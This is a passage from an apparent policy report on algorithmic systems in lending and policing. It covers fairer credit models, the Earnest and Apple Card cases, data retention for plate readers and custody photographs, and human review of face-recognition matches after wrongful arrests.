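Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists for *The Fair Lending Model*, an account of how US lenders look for fairer models. Most described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's. The more thorough search is much more likely to find a fairer model, because bias often comes from combinations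 of inputs, and removing them one by one can miss it.

Lenders also disagree about how well an alternative model must perform. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three standards lenders use. An alternative may have to come within one or two percentage points of the current model, fall within its margin of statistical error, or beat an earlier model the lender used. Some modelling teams are far stricter. One person Black and colleagues interviewed had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy was meaningful.

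Another interviewee complained that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it, yet wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination. The complaint seems fair, because a lender that can accept a 2% loss while it waits to retrain could probably accept the same loss to narrow a racial gap.

Business executives usually decide whether to adopt the fairer model, and they can overrule the fair-lending team. Modellers often can't see the results of the bias tests, because lenders worry that giving modellers data on race could lead to discrimination. One engineer described a process in which modellers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

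### The case against Earnest

Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, but denied the allegations. The allegations involve an exclusion rule, a model input and staff overrides, each of which needed a different remedy.

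Until June 2023, under the exclusion rule, the lender automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders) at the first stage, before assessing whether they could repay. A more accurate model or a lower cut-off would not have helped these applicants, and testing the model on those who got past the rule would not have revealed the problem. The Attorney General alleged that the rule risked discriminating by national origin. A lender may reasonably worry that an applicant will leave the country before repaying, but it could consider how long the applicant's visa lasts instead of refusing automatically.

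Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college. According to the Attorney General, this input was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, both in approvals and in loan terms. This was a fault in the model, because two people with the same finances could get different scores depending on where they had studied, and moving the cut-off would not have changed that.

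Staff overrides introduced a different kind of unfairness. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions, but until 2018 underwriters made them at their own discretion. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm, even if their score indicated a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and Earnest had no set practice for recording why.

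The Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the underwriters' habits became part of that model and would remain there even if Earnest took away the underwriters' discretion.

Applicants also had trouble finding out why they had been refused. Staff had to choose the reasons for a refusal from a menu that sometimes left out factors such as the college's default rate. If the real reason was missing, they picked another one, so an applicant could spend months fixing something that had not caused the refusal.

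Under the settlement, Earnest must test both its models and its exclusion rules for discrimination every year, and name someone responsible for the rules. It must keep records of underwriters' decisions for at least four years and stop using college default rates and rankings. It must also make sure that no model reproduces the green-card rule, a sensible precaution because a model trained on past refusals could learn the rule. The settlement does not include the number of people each practice affected, so we can't tell from it which did the most harm.

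### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar experience. Many people suspected that the algorithm used by Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer, discriminated against women.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence that the card's issuing bank had discriminated against women. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The bank could also explain its decision on every person who had complained to the department, using factors such as debts, income and missed payments.

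Couples who shared their money often had different credit records. Sometimes only one was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had just one. The bank's policies made these differences matter more. It did not let cardholders add their spouse as an authorised user, so each had to apply alone, and anyone unhappy with their limit had to wait six months to appeal. After the complaints, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It could have avoided much of the trouble with a better appeal process from the start.

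A striking difference between two people is therefore weak evidence that a model is biased. But the department compared women with men who had similar credit records, so it couldn't show whether those records already put women at a disadvantage, for instance because families had put mortgages in the husband's name. The department described unequal access to credit as a systemic problem.

### Thin credit files

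A cut-off can sort applicants only as accurately as the underlying scores allow, and scores are less accurate for people with thin credit files, meaning few past loans or a short credit history. Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this in *How Costly is Noise?*, using credit records covering 50 million Americans. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. For a widely used credit score, AUC was 7% lower for mortgage applicants from ethnic minorities than for others, and 9% lower for those on low incomes.

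Predictions were much more accurate for people with more accounts on file. AUC rose from 0.72 for people with one or two accounts to 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Differences in the content of credit files explained roughly half of the accuracy gap between the two groups. Training a separate model for each group, or giving minority applicants more weight in the training data, barely changed the gap.

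A simplified example shows why moving the cut-off can't solve this. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a 96% chance of repaying and the other half have a 60% chance. The model's scores are calibrated for both groups, but they distinguish the two halves only in the group with full credit files. A lender with a cut-off of 80% approves the more reliable half of that group. Everyone in the group with thin files gets the average score of 78%, so the lender refuses them all.

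If the lender lowers the cut-off for the second group to 78%, it approves everyone in that group. With the costs used earlier, it loses $10 per loan on average, and half the new borrowers have only a 60% chance of repaying, so their credit scores fall on average. No cut-off separates the reliable half from the rest, so equalising the approval rates would mean choosing borrowers by lottery.

Blattner and Nelson conclude that the remedy has to be better data. In their simulation of the US mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

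Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, argue that better modelling can help. They trained a machine-learning model on the kind of credit-file data that ordinary scores use, from a panel of one million US households between 2004 and 2015. Average AUC rose from about 0.85 for a conventional score to 0.91 for theirs, and accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. Their model gave less weight to length of credit history and recent credit applications, which tend to count against people who are just starting out.

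Both studies could be right, because a better model can narrow the accuracy gap without closing it. Blattner and Nelson may have underestimated what a stronger model could do, since their own models performed only about as well as the commercial score. However, they had better data on group membership, because Albanesi and Vamossy knew people's postal areas but not their race. A lender should probably try a better model first, because that needs no new data, and then see how much of the gap remains.

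Cut-offs can also keep credit files thin. Someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, so a refusal today can make their score less accurate for years. How long credit bureaus keep old defaults on file also affects scores.

### The loans that nobody made

Lenders find out who repays only among the people they approve. They see their mistake when a borrower defaults, but not when they refuse someone who would have repaid. A lender that learns only from the mistakes it sees will therefore tend to make its cut-off too strict.

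A lower cut-off is difficult to test. The lender may know that borrowers who scored between 80% and 85% repaid as predicted, but it has no repayment record for applicants it refused at 75%. The few applicants with similar scores whom staff approved anyway can be misleading evidence, because an underwriter may have had reassuring information about them that the model lacked. Retraining the model only on approved borrowers can distort its future scores in the same way.

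People whose mortgage applications failed have no repayment record on those mortgages. In one of two methods they used to fill this gap, Blattner and Nelson looked at how these people repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, defaults on other loans were a good guide to defaults on mortgages. But this method can't be used for people with no other loans, who often have the thinnest credit files.

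Their other method used inspections under a US law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Shortly before an inspection, banks approve more loans there, including some they would normally refuse. The repayment records of those extra borrowers show how applicants who usually fall just below the cut-off would repay, but not how people much further below it would.

A lender can get more direct evidence by approving a random sample of applicants below its cut-off. In the earlier example, lending to 1,000 people with predicted repayment chances of 75% would cost about $25,000 if the predictions were right. The lender could then estimate their true repayment rate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to tell 75% from 80%. It should exclude anyone likely to be worse off with a loan, which in this example means people with predicted chances below 67%. It would learn very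 little about the riskiest applicants, but it has no good reason to lend to them.

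## Deciding how long data is kept and who may search it

Deployers also decide how long to keep the data their systems collect. Once a system has been running for longer than its retention period,

records held = records collected per day × days kept.

A camera that reads 10,000 number plates a day holds about 21 records under a three-minute retention rule and 300,000 under a thirty-day rule. The camera and the plate-reading model are the same in both cases.

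The three-minute rule lets police find out whether a wanted car is passing now, while the thirty-day rule also lets them look up where anyone's car was three weeks ago. A driver who passes the camera on the way to work and back leaves about 44 records over thirty days, enough to show when they usually leave home and which days they didn't make the trip.

A larger store of photographs also produces more false matches, as a longer watchlist does. People find new uses for stored data because searching it is much easier than collecting it again.

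### Plate readers and outside searches

New Hampshire law requires police to delete license plate records within three minutes, with exceptions such as when a plate leads to an arrest or belongs to a wanted vehicle. Flock Safety, which supplies plate readers to thousands of US police forces, keeps records for thirty days by default, 14,400 times as long.

Flock also lets a police force share its records with others, including through a national search. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that local police had run more than 4,000 searches on behalf of federal officers or with a possible link to immigration. It also reported that an officer in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and given her abortion as the reason. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, and Flock defended the search as an attempt to find a missing person. Documents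 that came out later that year showed deputies had been investigating the fetus's death.

In August 2025, the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to the state's plate data, despite a state law restricting such sharing. Flock paused its trials with federal agencies and admitted that it had communicated poorly about them. It also began labelling federal users separately and filtering out searches whose stated reason was illegal in the state concerned. Because the filter relies on the reason an officer types, it can catch a search labelled "immigration" but would probably miss the same search labelled "investigation".

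A three-minute retention limit would have made almost all of these searches useless, no matter who had access. Access limits are weaker because they depend on each force choosing its partners carefully and on officers giving honest reasons.

Other companies can also find uses for the data. Flock says it will not add face recognition, but the company VIDIZMO offered a Tennessee police official a way to search Flock data by face, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes an AI tool that British police have for analysing plate records to track drivers and pick out "suspicious" journeys. Such a tool needs a history of journeys, so three minutes of data would not be enough.

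### Live scans and custody photographs

British police can keep custody photographs for decades, but their live cameras delete the biometric data of unmatched passers-by at once, as Holgate and Farbey explain. Officers therefore can't use the system a week later to find out whether someone it didn't match was in the crowd.

The Police National Database, by contrast, keeps about 19 million custody photographs searchable (POST gives more than 16.5 million facial records). Police took many of them before anyone could search the database by face. In January 2014, Alastair MacGregor, then the biometrics commissioner, heard that police were exploring face search. Three months later, according to Wilding, he learned that they had already uploaded 12 million photographs and that face search had gone live five days earlier. Someone arrested in 2010 could now become a suspect through a face search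 without any further contact with the police.

Searches rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021, then jumped to 85,000 in 2022 after an upgrade to the algorithm. At the latest rate of about 290,000 searches a year, a photograph that stays in the database for five years is compared almost 1.5 million times.

The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software gives a rough idea of the risk. At a threshold of 0.85, its results imply about one false match per 90 million comparisons. If every photograph carried the same risk, one kept for five years would have a 1.6% chance of being falsely matched at least once, and one kept for 75 years would have a 22% chance. The real risk varies between photographs, and operators should reject many false matches before police act on them, but keeping a photograph longer still creates more chances for a mistake.

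One such mistake led police to arrest Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, in January 2026 for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. They held him for about ten hours. The software had matched CCTV footage of the burglar to a 2021 photograph of Choudhury, according to Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Police had taken the photograph when they wrongly arrested him after someone attacked him on a night out. They had released him without charge but kept the picture.

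The photograph's age may have made the mistake more likely. Choudhury was 26 when police arrested him for the burglary, but the photograph showed him at about 21. He thought the man in the footage looked about 18.

The software's false match and the officers' decision that the two men looked alike also contributed to the arrest. But if police had deleted the photograph in 2021, the software could not have matched it to the burglar. Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. They have now taken a second photograph of Choudhury, who fears that it will lead to more arrests.

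### People whom no court convicted

In 2012, the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy on keeping photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful. The policy treated them the same as convicted people, and the six-year retention period was disproportionate, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*.

The government responded with the Home Office's *Custody Image Review* (2017), which relies largely on people asking for their own pictures to be deleted. An unconvicted person can write to the force that arrested them to request this. The force must start from a presumption in favour of deletion, subject to certain exceptions, as Iain Gould's *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (2026) explains. If nobody applies, or the force refuses, it should delete the picture at its next scheduled review unless it has an exceptional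 reason to keep it. The presumption is stronger for people who were under 18 at the time. Convicted people can also apply, but forces need only consider their requests six or ten years after the conviction, according to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2017).

Someone who doesn't apply may wait a very long time for deletion. Gould, Choudhury's lawyer, writes in *What You Need to Know About the Deletion of Records* that police keep the photograph until the person would be 100 years old, even if they destroy the person's DNA and fingerprints. Gould has an interest because he represents people in claims against the police, but Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner, also found in 2021 that forces kept most custody photographs indefinitely, whether or not the person had a conviction.

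A police force that takes 100,000 photographs a year and keeps them for six years will eventually hold 600,000. If it instead keeps each photograph until the person turns 100, and people are 25 on average when arrested, it will eventually hold 7.5 million.

A system that relies on people applying for deletion mainly protects those who know they can apply. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner recommended that Staffordshire Police tell people leaving custody about their right to request deletion. This would cost little and be useful, but automatically deleting the photograph when a case ends without a conviction would protect far more people.

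In 2023, Sampson estimated that the database probably held several million photographs unlawfully. The Home Office attributed this to the database's lack of a bulk-deletion function, but police could still delete pictures one by one. If there were three million and each took ten minutes to check and remove, the job would take 500,000 hours, or about 300 people working for a year. That is a lot of work, but not impossible for more than 40 police forces over more than a decade.

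Deleting three million of the 19 million photographs would also cut false matches by about 16% at the same threshold, if those photographs were as likely as the others to cause false matches.

Britain has carried out a mass deletion before. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the indefinite retention of DNA and fingerprints from two people without convictions, one of whom was 11 when police arrested him. The court objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate nature of the power" to keep them. *Acquitted, but Still on File* (Everyday Human Rights, 2026) credits the case with forcing Britain to delete millions of DNA profiles. The 2012 law that now limits how long police can keep DNA and fingerprints does not cover custody photographs.

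Recent checks suggest that the problem continues. The ICO made 107 recommendations to five forces in audits it reported on in August 2026, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. According to Local Government Lawyer, one area for improvement was making sure that pictures for retrospective searches come from appropriate sources and that forces don't keep them longer than necessary. Sources matter because police have also searched passport and immigration photographs, which people provided for a different purpose. In November, the police inspectorate also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

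A court can also order a closer review of a single record. In September 2026, the High Court ruled against Warwickshire Police for refusing to delete an allegation that an autistic boy, aged eight at the time, had stamped on a riding stable employee's foot and made threats. The force had misapplied the guidance, breached his right to private life and discriminated against him because of his disability, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *The limits of police record retention* (2026). The case did not involve face recognition, but it shows that keeping a record is not always the safe choice for a police force.

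The Home Office says a new algorithm for retrospective searches will be available to forces from 2027. It may well make fewer mistakes, but it will still put unconvicted people at risk if police search the same photographs. Forces should delete the photographs they have no right to keep before they switch to the new algorithm. The government has promised a new legal code for police use of face recognition. The code could set a retention period for custody photographs and require automatic deletion.

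### When a debt disappears from the record

Credit agencies face a similar choice about old debts. In Germany, a court can release someone from their remaining debts after insolvency, and the public insolvency register shows this for six months. SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, copied the information and kept it for three years. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22 that private agencies may not keep it longer than the public register does.

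The court reasoned that the release is meant to help people take part in economic life again, which is harder if lenders can still see the insolvency. Earlier that year, SCHUFA had already cut its retention period to six months. A former debtor could then look like a better risk without any change to SCHUFA's scoring model.

Deleting old credit records can help some borrowers and hurt others. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) followed people's credit files as their bankruptcies were removed under a US rule that deletes them from credit reports after ten years. Their scores rose and lenders gave them more credit, especially if the rest of their record was good. Later, their scores fell again and they defaulted more often than lenders would have expected from the improved scores. Those who repaid had gained a fresh start, but the others ended up with new defaults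 and their lenders lost money.

Deletion can also hurt people who never defaulted. In 2012, Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) used machine learning to estimate how losing these records changed each borrower's predicted risk. It then compared changes in borrowing between people whose predicted risk had moved in different directions.

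| Group | Change in borrowing |
|---|---|
| People who now looked less risky | +11.8% |
| People who now looked riskier | −6.4% |
| All borrowers | −3.5% |

Total borrowing fell because the people who now looked riskier had done far more of the borrowing. Among people without defaults, predicted risk rose most for poorer borrowers with short credit histories. Lenders could no longer use a clean record to tell them apart from people who had defaulted.

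The effect of deleting default records depends on the mix of borrowers. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and people with clean records have a 90% chance while past defaulters have a 60% chance. Once the records are deleted, the lender can't tell the two groups apart and must judge every applicant by the average. If defaulters are 20% of applicants, the average is 84% and everyone gets a loan. If they are 40%, the average is 78% and the lender rejects everyone.

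The Chilean result is therefore a poor guide to the SCHUFA ruling, which affects a much smaller group. It is still a good reason to check who else would be harmed before deleting a large share of all default records at once. A regulator could start by deleting records of small or old debts, which may predict less about future repayment, and compare borrowing before and after.

### The case for keeping more

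The best argument for longer retention is that nobody knows in advance which records will matter. A person released without charge may commit a serious crime years later, and a stored photograph could identify them. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without retrospective face search and typically minutes with it. But that time saving comes from searching photographs in general and doesn't show the benefit of keeping those of unconvicted people. To justify keeping them, police would need to show how many correct identifications came from these photographs and how many of those people they would otherwise have missed.

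Keeping poor-quality photographs is even harder to justify, because keeping them longer won't make them useful for face searches. Police Scotland saved custody photographs at too small a size and compressed them too heavily for face searches in the national database, according to Police Professional's *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected*.

Deleting data too early can protect the deployer instead of the public. Harbottle & Lewis' *Reel trouble* describes a case in which Greater Manchester Police held someone in custody for 48 hours in February 2021 and recorded them on CCTV. Footage was normally kept for 90 days, but the force asked the station to keep this footage longer after learning of serious allegations against officers. Some of it later went missing, and the ICO reprimanded the force. People challenging a decision by an AI system may need its records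 just as much, including the image it searched with, the results and the threshold.

Immediate deletion also makes live face recognition harder to check, but police forces can still test for missed matches with their own staff and estimate the crowd's demographic make-up without keeping images of anyone's face.

### Setting a period and controlling searches

A deployer can start by finding out how old records are when they prove useful. Suppose a police force reviews the cases in which plate searches helped and finds that 80% used records less than a week old, 95% used records less than two weeks old, and the rest used records up to thirty days old. Keeping records for two weeks instead of one doubles the number stored and helps with another 15% of these cases. Keeping them for thirty days more than doubles the number again and helps with the last 5%. The force can then decide whether those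 last cases are serious enough to justify tracking every other driver for that long.

One retention period rarely suits all data. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* recommends that police never keep convicted people's biometric data indefinitely without periodic review, but keep data from unsolved crime scenes for as long as they need it. If someone complains or a record becomes evidence, staff should be able to preserve the relevant record without keeping everyone else's longer.

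Records should be deleted automatically at the end of the retention period, and staff should have to give a reason to stop the deletion. Before buying a system, the deployer should check that it can delete records in bulk and remove them from backups. The deployer also needs an agreement on deletion with anyone who receives copies, because otherwise another agency could download the data on day 29 of a thirty-day limit and keep it for years.

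Access should start with the staff who need the data for their own cases. An outside agency should have to give a case number and a specific reason, and someone at the force that owns the data should have to approve each request. Urgent cases, such as kidnappings, may need approval within minutes, but they don't require permanent access for thousands of other agencies. Any new kind of search, such as face recognition on plate-reader pictures, should need the same approval as a new system.

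The system should log who ran each search, for whom, in which case, what they searched for and what they did with the results. Someone outside the team should check a random sample of the logs against the case files, since an officer can type a false reason, and look for unusual patterns, such as one officer repeatedly searching for the same car. The logs need to be kept longer than the data, because a victim of stalking or an unlawful search may not find out until months after the original records have been deleted. The logs can also reveal sensitive information about the people police searched for, so they need their own strict access limits.

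## Reviewing alerts and escalating them

Police forces and technology companies often answer worries about false alerts by pointing out that a person checks each one. In the formula for expected harm, r is the share of false alerts that this review stops before they hurt anyone. A deployer that relies on review without measuring r can only guess how much harm it prevents.

The Home Office relied on human review when the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the Police National Database's face-search software. A trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match and seek other evidence before acting on it. The Home Office added that these safeguards "have always been in place", and the police reissued their training and guidance. How well these safeguards work depends on how accurately people can compare faces and what they do once they think two faces match.

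### Why a face match is hard to check

If the person in the picture isn't in the database, the top results of a face search are the strangers who look most like them. The reviewer therefore has to tell the person apart from people the software selected for their resemblance, which is much harder than telling apart two random people.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people pick out a matching face from the software's results. The researchers used an older version of the Cognitec software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half the lists, they replaced the weakest result with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or answer that none of the faces matched.

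| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff, who check about 60 such lists a day at work. Length of service made no difference to scores. But individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, so an employer could probably improve accuracy more by testing people before giving them this job than by waiting for them to gain experience.

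The examiners did better because they chose the wrong person less often, though they overlooked the right person about as often as everyone else. That is useful in police work, where choosing the wrong person can lead to an arrest. But the 69% is a rough figure because there were only seven examiners, and the study could not separate the effect of their training from natural talent.

These error rates don't transfer directly to the police. Some of the passport photographs were taken about ten years apart, and an investigator can take longer than 18 seconds, but passport photographs are much clearer than most CCTV. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that even in an easier task, comparing a photograph with a person standing in front of them, passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else.

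### How the software's answer sways the reviewer

Reviewers also know what the software has decided. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether this matters by asking 376 volunteers to judge twelve pairs of faces. One group judged them unaided. The others saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people", and believed that a computer or another human had chosen the label. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the faces.

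The labels shifted the volunteers' answers by a full step on a seven-point scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the pictures showed the same person. The volunteers were just as good at telling the pairs apart as before, but their threshold for calling two faces a match changed. An alert works like a "same person" label, so it probably makes reviewers more willing to accept every match they see, including the false ones.

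Warning reviewers not to trust the computer may not help much. The volunteers said they trusted computers more than humans, yet labels from both had the same effect. In earlier experiments, described in Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people found it harder to overrule a wrong label than to judge the faces with no label. A 2025 study, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, reports that people in those experiments followed the labels even when the researchers had told them not to.

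Other details on the screen can mislead reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, had 149 American adults act as forensic examiners. Each saw a picture of a robber and three lookalikes, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the robber, although the scores did not affect whom they finally picked. In a second task, they most often picked whichever man had a note saying he had committed similar crimes. Police reviewers often have such notes, because their databases consist largely of people with arrest records.

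In the task with the scores, 74% of participants picked one of the three men, although all three were presumably innocent people whose photographs the researchers had found online. The researchers weren't looking for this result, but it may be the most worrying one. The participants were untrained volunteers, and most failed an attention check, so professionals should do better. But Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches, and working examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top.

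*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a 2024 study, found that the software's answer also helped people notice the rare pairs that showed two different people, though it could bias them. Hiding the answer completely would therefore remove useful information. It would be better for reviewers to record their own judgement first, with the results in random order, and see the scores and any personal details afterwards.

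### When the second check repeats the first

Requiring two reviewers to agree lets far fewer mistakes through than relying on one, but only if they make different mistakes. If one case resembles another closely enough to fool both reviewers, the second check adds little.

Police often use a witness as a second check on a facial recognition match. They put the suspect in a photo lineup with five other people, known as fillers, and ask the witness to pick out the culprit. But unlike the fillers, the suspect was chosen by the software for looking like the culprit. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this a rigged lineup.

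A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness picks the suspect 60% of the time when the suspect is guilty, and picks someone 60% of the time when the culprit isn't in the lineup. In a fair lineup of six, an innocent suspect gets a sixth of those mistaken picks, and so is picked 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, which raises a 50% chance of guilt to 86%. If the innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit and is picked, say, 50% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt only to 55%. The witness may be equally confident in both lineups.

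Detroit police investigating a shop theft ran a face recognition search with a dark, blurred picture from the shop's security video. They then showed the video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who hadn't seen the crime, and the employee picked Robert Williams out of a set of photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The employee was comparing the same two faces that the software had compared. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 without checking his alibi.

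A single match can also look like several pieces of evidence as it passes between organisations. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler describe how this happened to Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list replied with a face-search match. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that Williams's name came from face recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. All three counties issued warrants, and Williams spent six months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland.

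### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US after false face matches by March 2026. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, have since listed 14, the earliest from 2019. Most of the people on their list are Black. The total is at least 15, because their list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 and who later showed that he had not been at the bank.

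At least seven of the 14 arrests followed lineups built around the software's match. In other cases, officers just compared the two pictures themselves. Many ignored evidence that should have ended the investigation:

- Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and the woman in the video was not.
- Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.
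- Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.
- A Florida man named Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles away. They used the match to discredit his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, when they should have used the alibi to test the match.

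The consequences can be severe even when the charges fail. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood and steered the victim towards identifying him. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota and lost her home. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that in September 2026 she sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

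Fifteen is a small number compared with all the arrests made from face recognition. New York's police alone made 2,878 in their first five years of using it, and a spokesman disputes that any of the force's arrests based on matches were false, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. But the known cases are a minimum, because they tend to become public when the charges fail and the person sues. Someone with no alibi might never clear their name. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, says in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* that people facing a face match and a lineup identification are often under great pressure to plead guilty. Nobody can work out the true rate of false arrests without an audit of past cases.

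Police forces often already had rules against relying on a match alone. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) quotes Detroit's policy that a match is only a lead, along with similar warnings from many other forces. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports Detroit police's reply that they wrote a specific policy, with three independent sign-offs, after the Robert Williams case. Yet they arrested Woodruff in 2023. New York also has a detailed protocol, but it did not protect Trevis Williams.

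These warnings required "further investigation" without specifying what would count, so officers could satisfy them with a lineup that repeated the software's mistake. Officers who ignore the warnings may now face greater legal risk. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to proceed, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The complaint alleges that the detective's department treated matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

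### Detroit's rules for acting on a match

In June 2024, Detroit settled with Robert Williams, paying him $300,000 and adopting rules that specify what officers need before each step. The terms are in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

1. Officers may request a search only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead it produces.

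2. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence, independent of the face search, links the suspect to the crime.

3. The lineup can't include the photograph that the search found. Only people who saw the culprit in person can take part. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows them one photograph at a time, and nobody tells them about the face search.

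4. A face match and a lineup identification together are still not enough for an arrest. Officers need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders.

5. Any warrant request must include a report on the search, with the picture's defects and the number of other photographs of the suspect in the database.

The last detail can give a reason to doubt a lead. Suppose the database holds six photographs of a man but the search returned only one. If he were the person in the video, several of the others should probably have matched too.

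The second and fourth rules probably account for most of the benefit. Using a different photograph of the suspect in the lineup helps less, because a lookalike will still resemble the culprit. But if officers must first find, for example, phone records that put the suspect near the scene, most innocent lookalikes will never reach a lineup. If 2% of innocent suspects happen to have such evidence against them, the rule stops 98% of false leads, however closely the suspects resemble the culprit.

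If police must find independent evidence, they will drop some correct leads when they can't find it. That seems acceptable when a search could lead to an arrest. Police can still keep looking for evidence, and the suspect's name remains a useful lead.

Detroit must also audit its face-search cases from 2017 to 2023 and tell prosecutors about any arrest that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The ACLU's list includes no Detroit arrest after February 2023. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because wrongful arrests can take years to become known. Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law.

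### Making review effective

Detroit's rules make the evidence independent, but reviewers also need enough time, the authority to reject a match, and feedback on their mistakes.

The deployer should work out how long each check takes and send reviewers only as many alerts as they have time to check. If a careful comparison takes five minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for this work, that person can check 72 alerts a day. Sending them 300 a day leaves 72 seconds for each. The deployer could solve this problem by raising the alert threshold or adding reviewers, but not by telling reviewers to be careful.

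A reviewer who doubts a match must also be able to dismiss it. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge doubted that they had the right man but questioned him anyway. A rule could require officers to let a person go once they conclude that the faces probably don't match, unless they have another reason for suspicion. Managers should also avoid judging reviewers by the number of matches they confirm.

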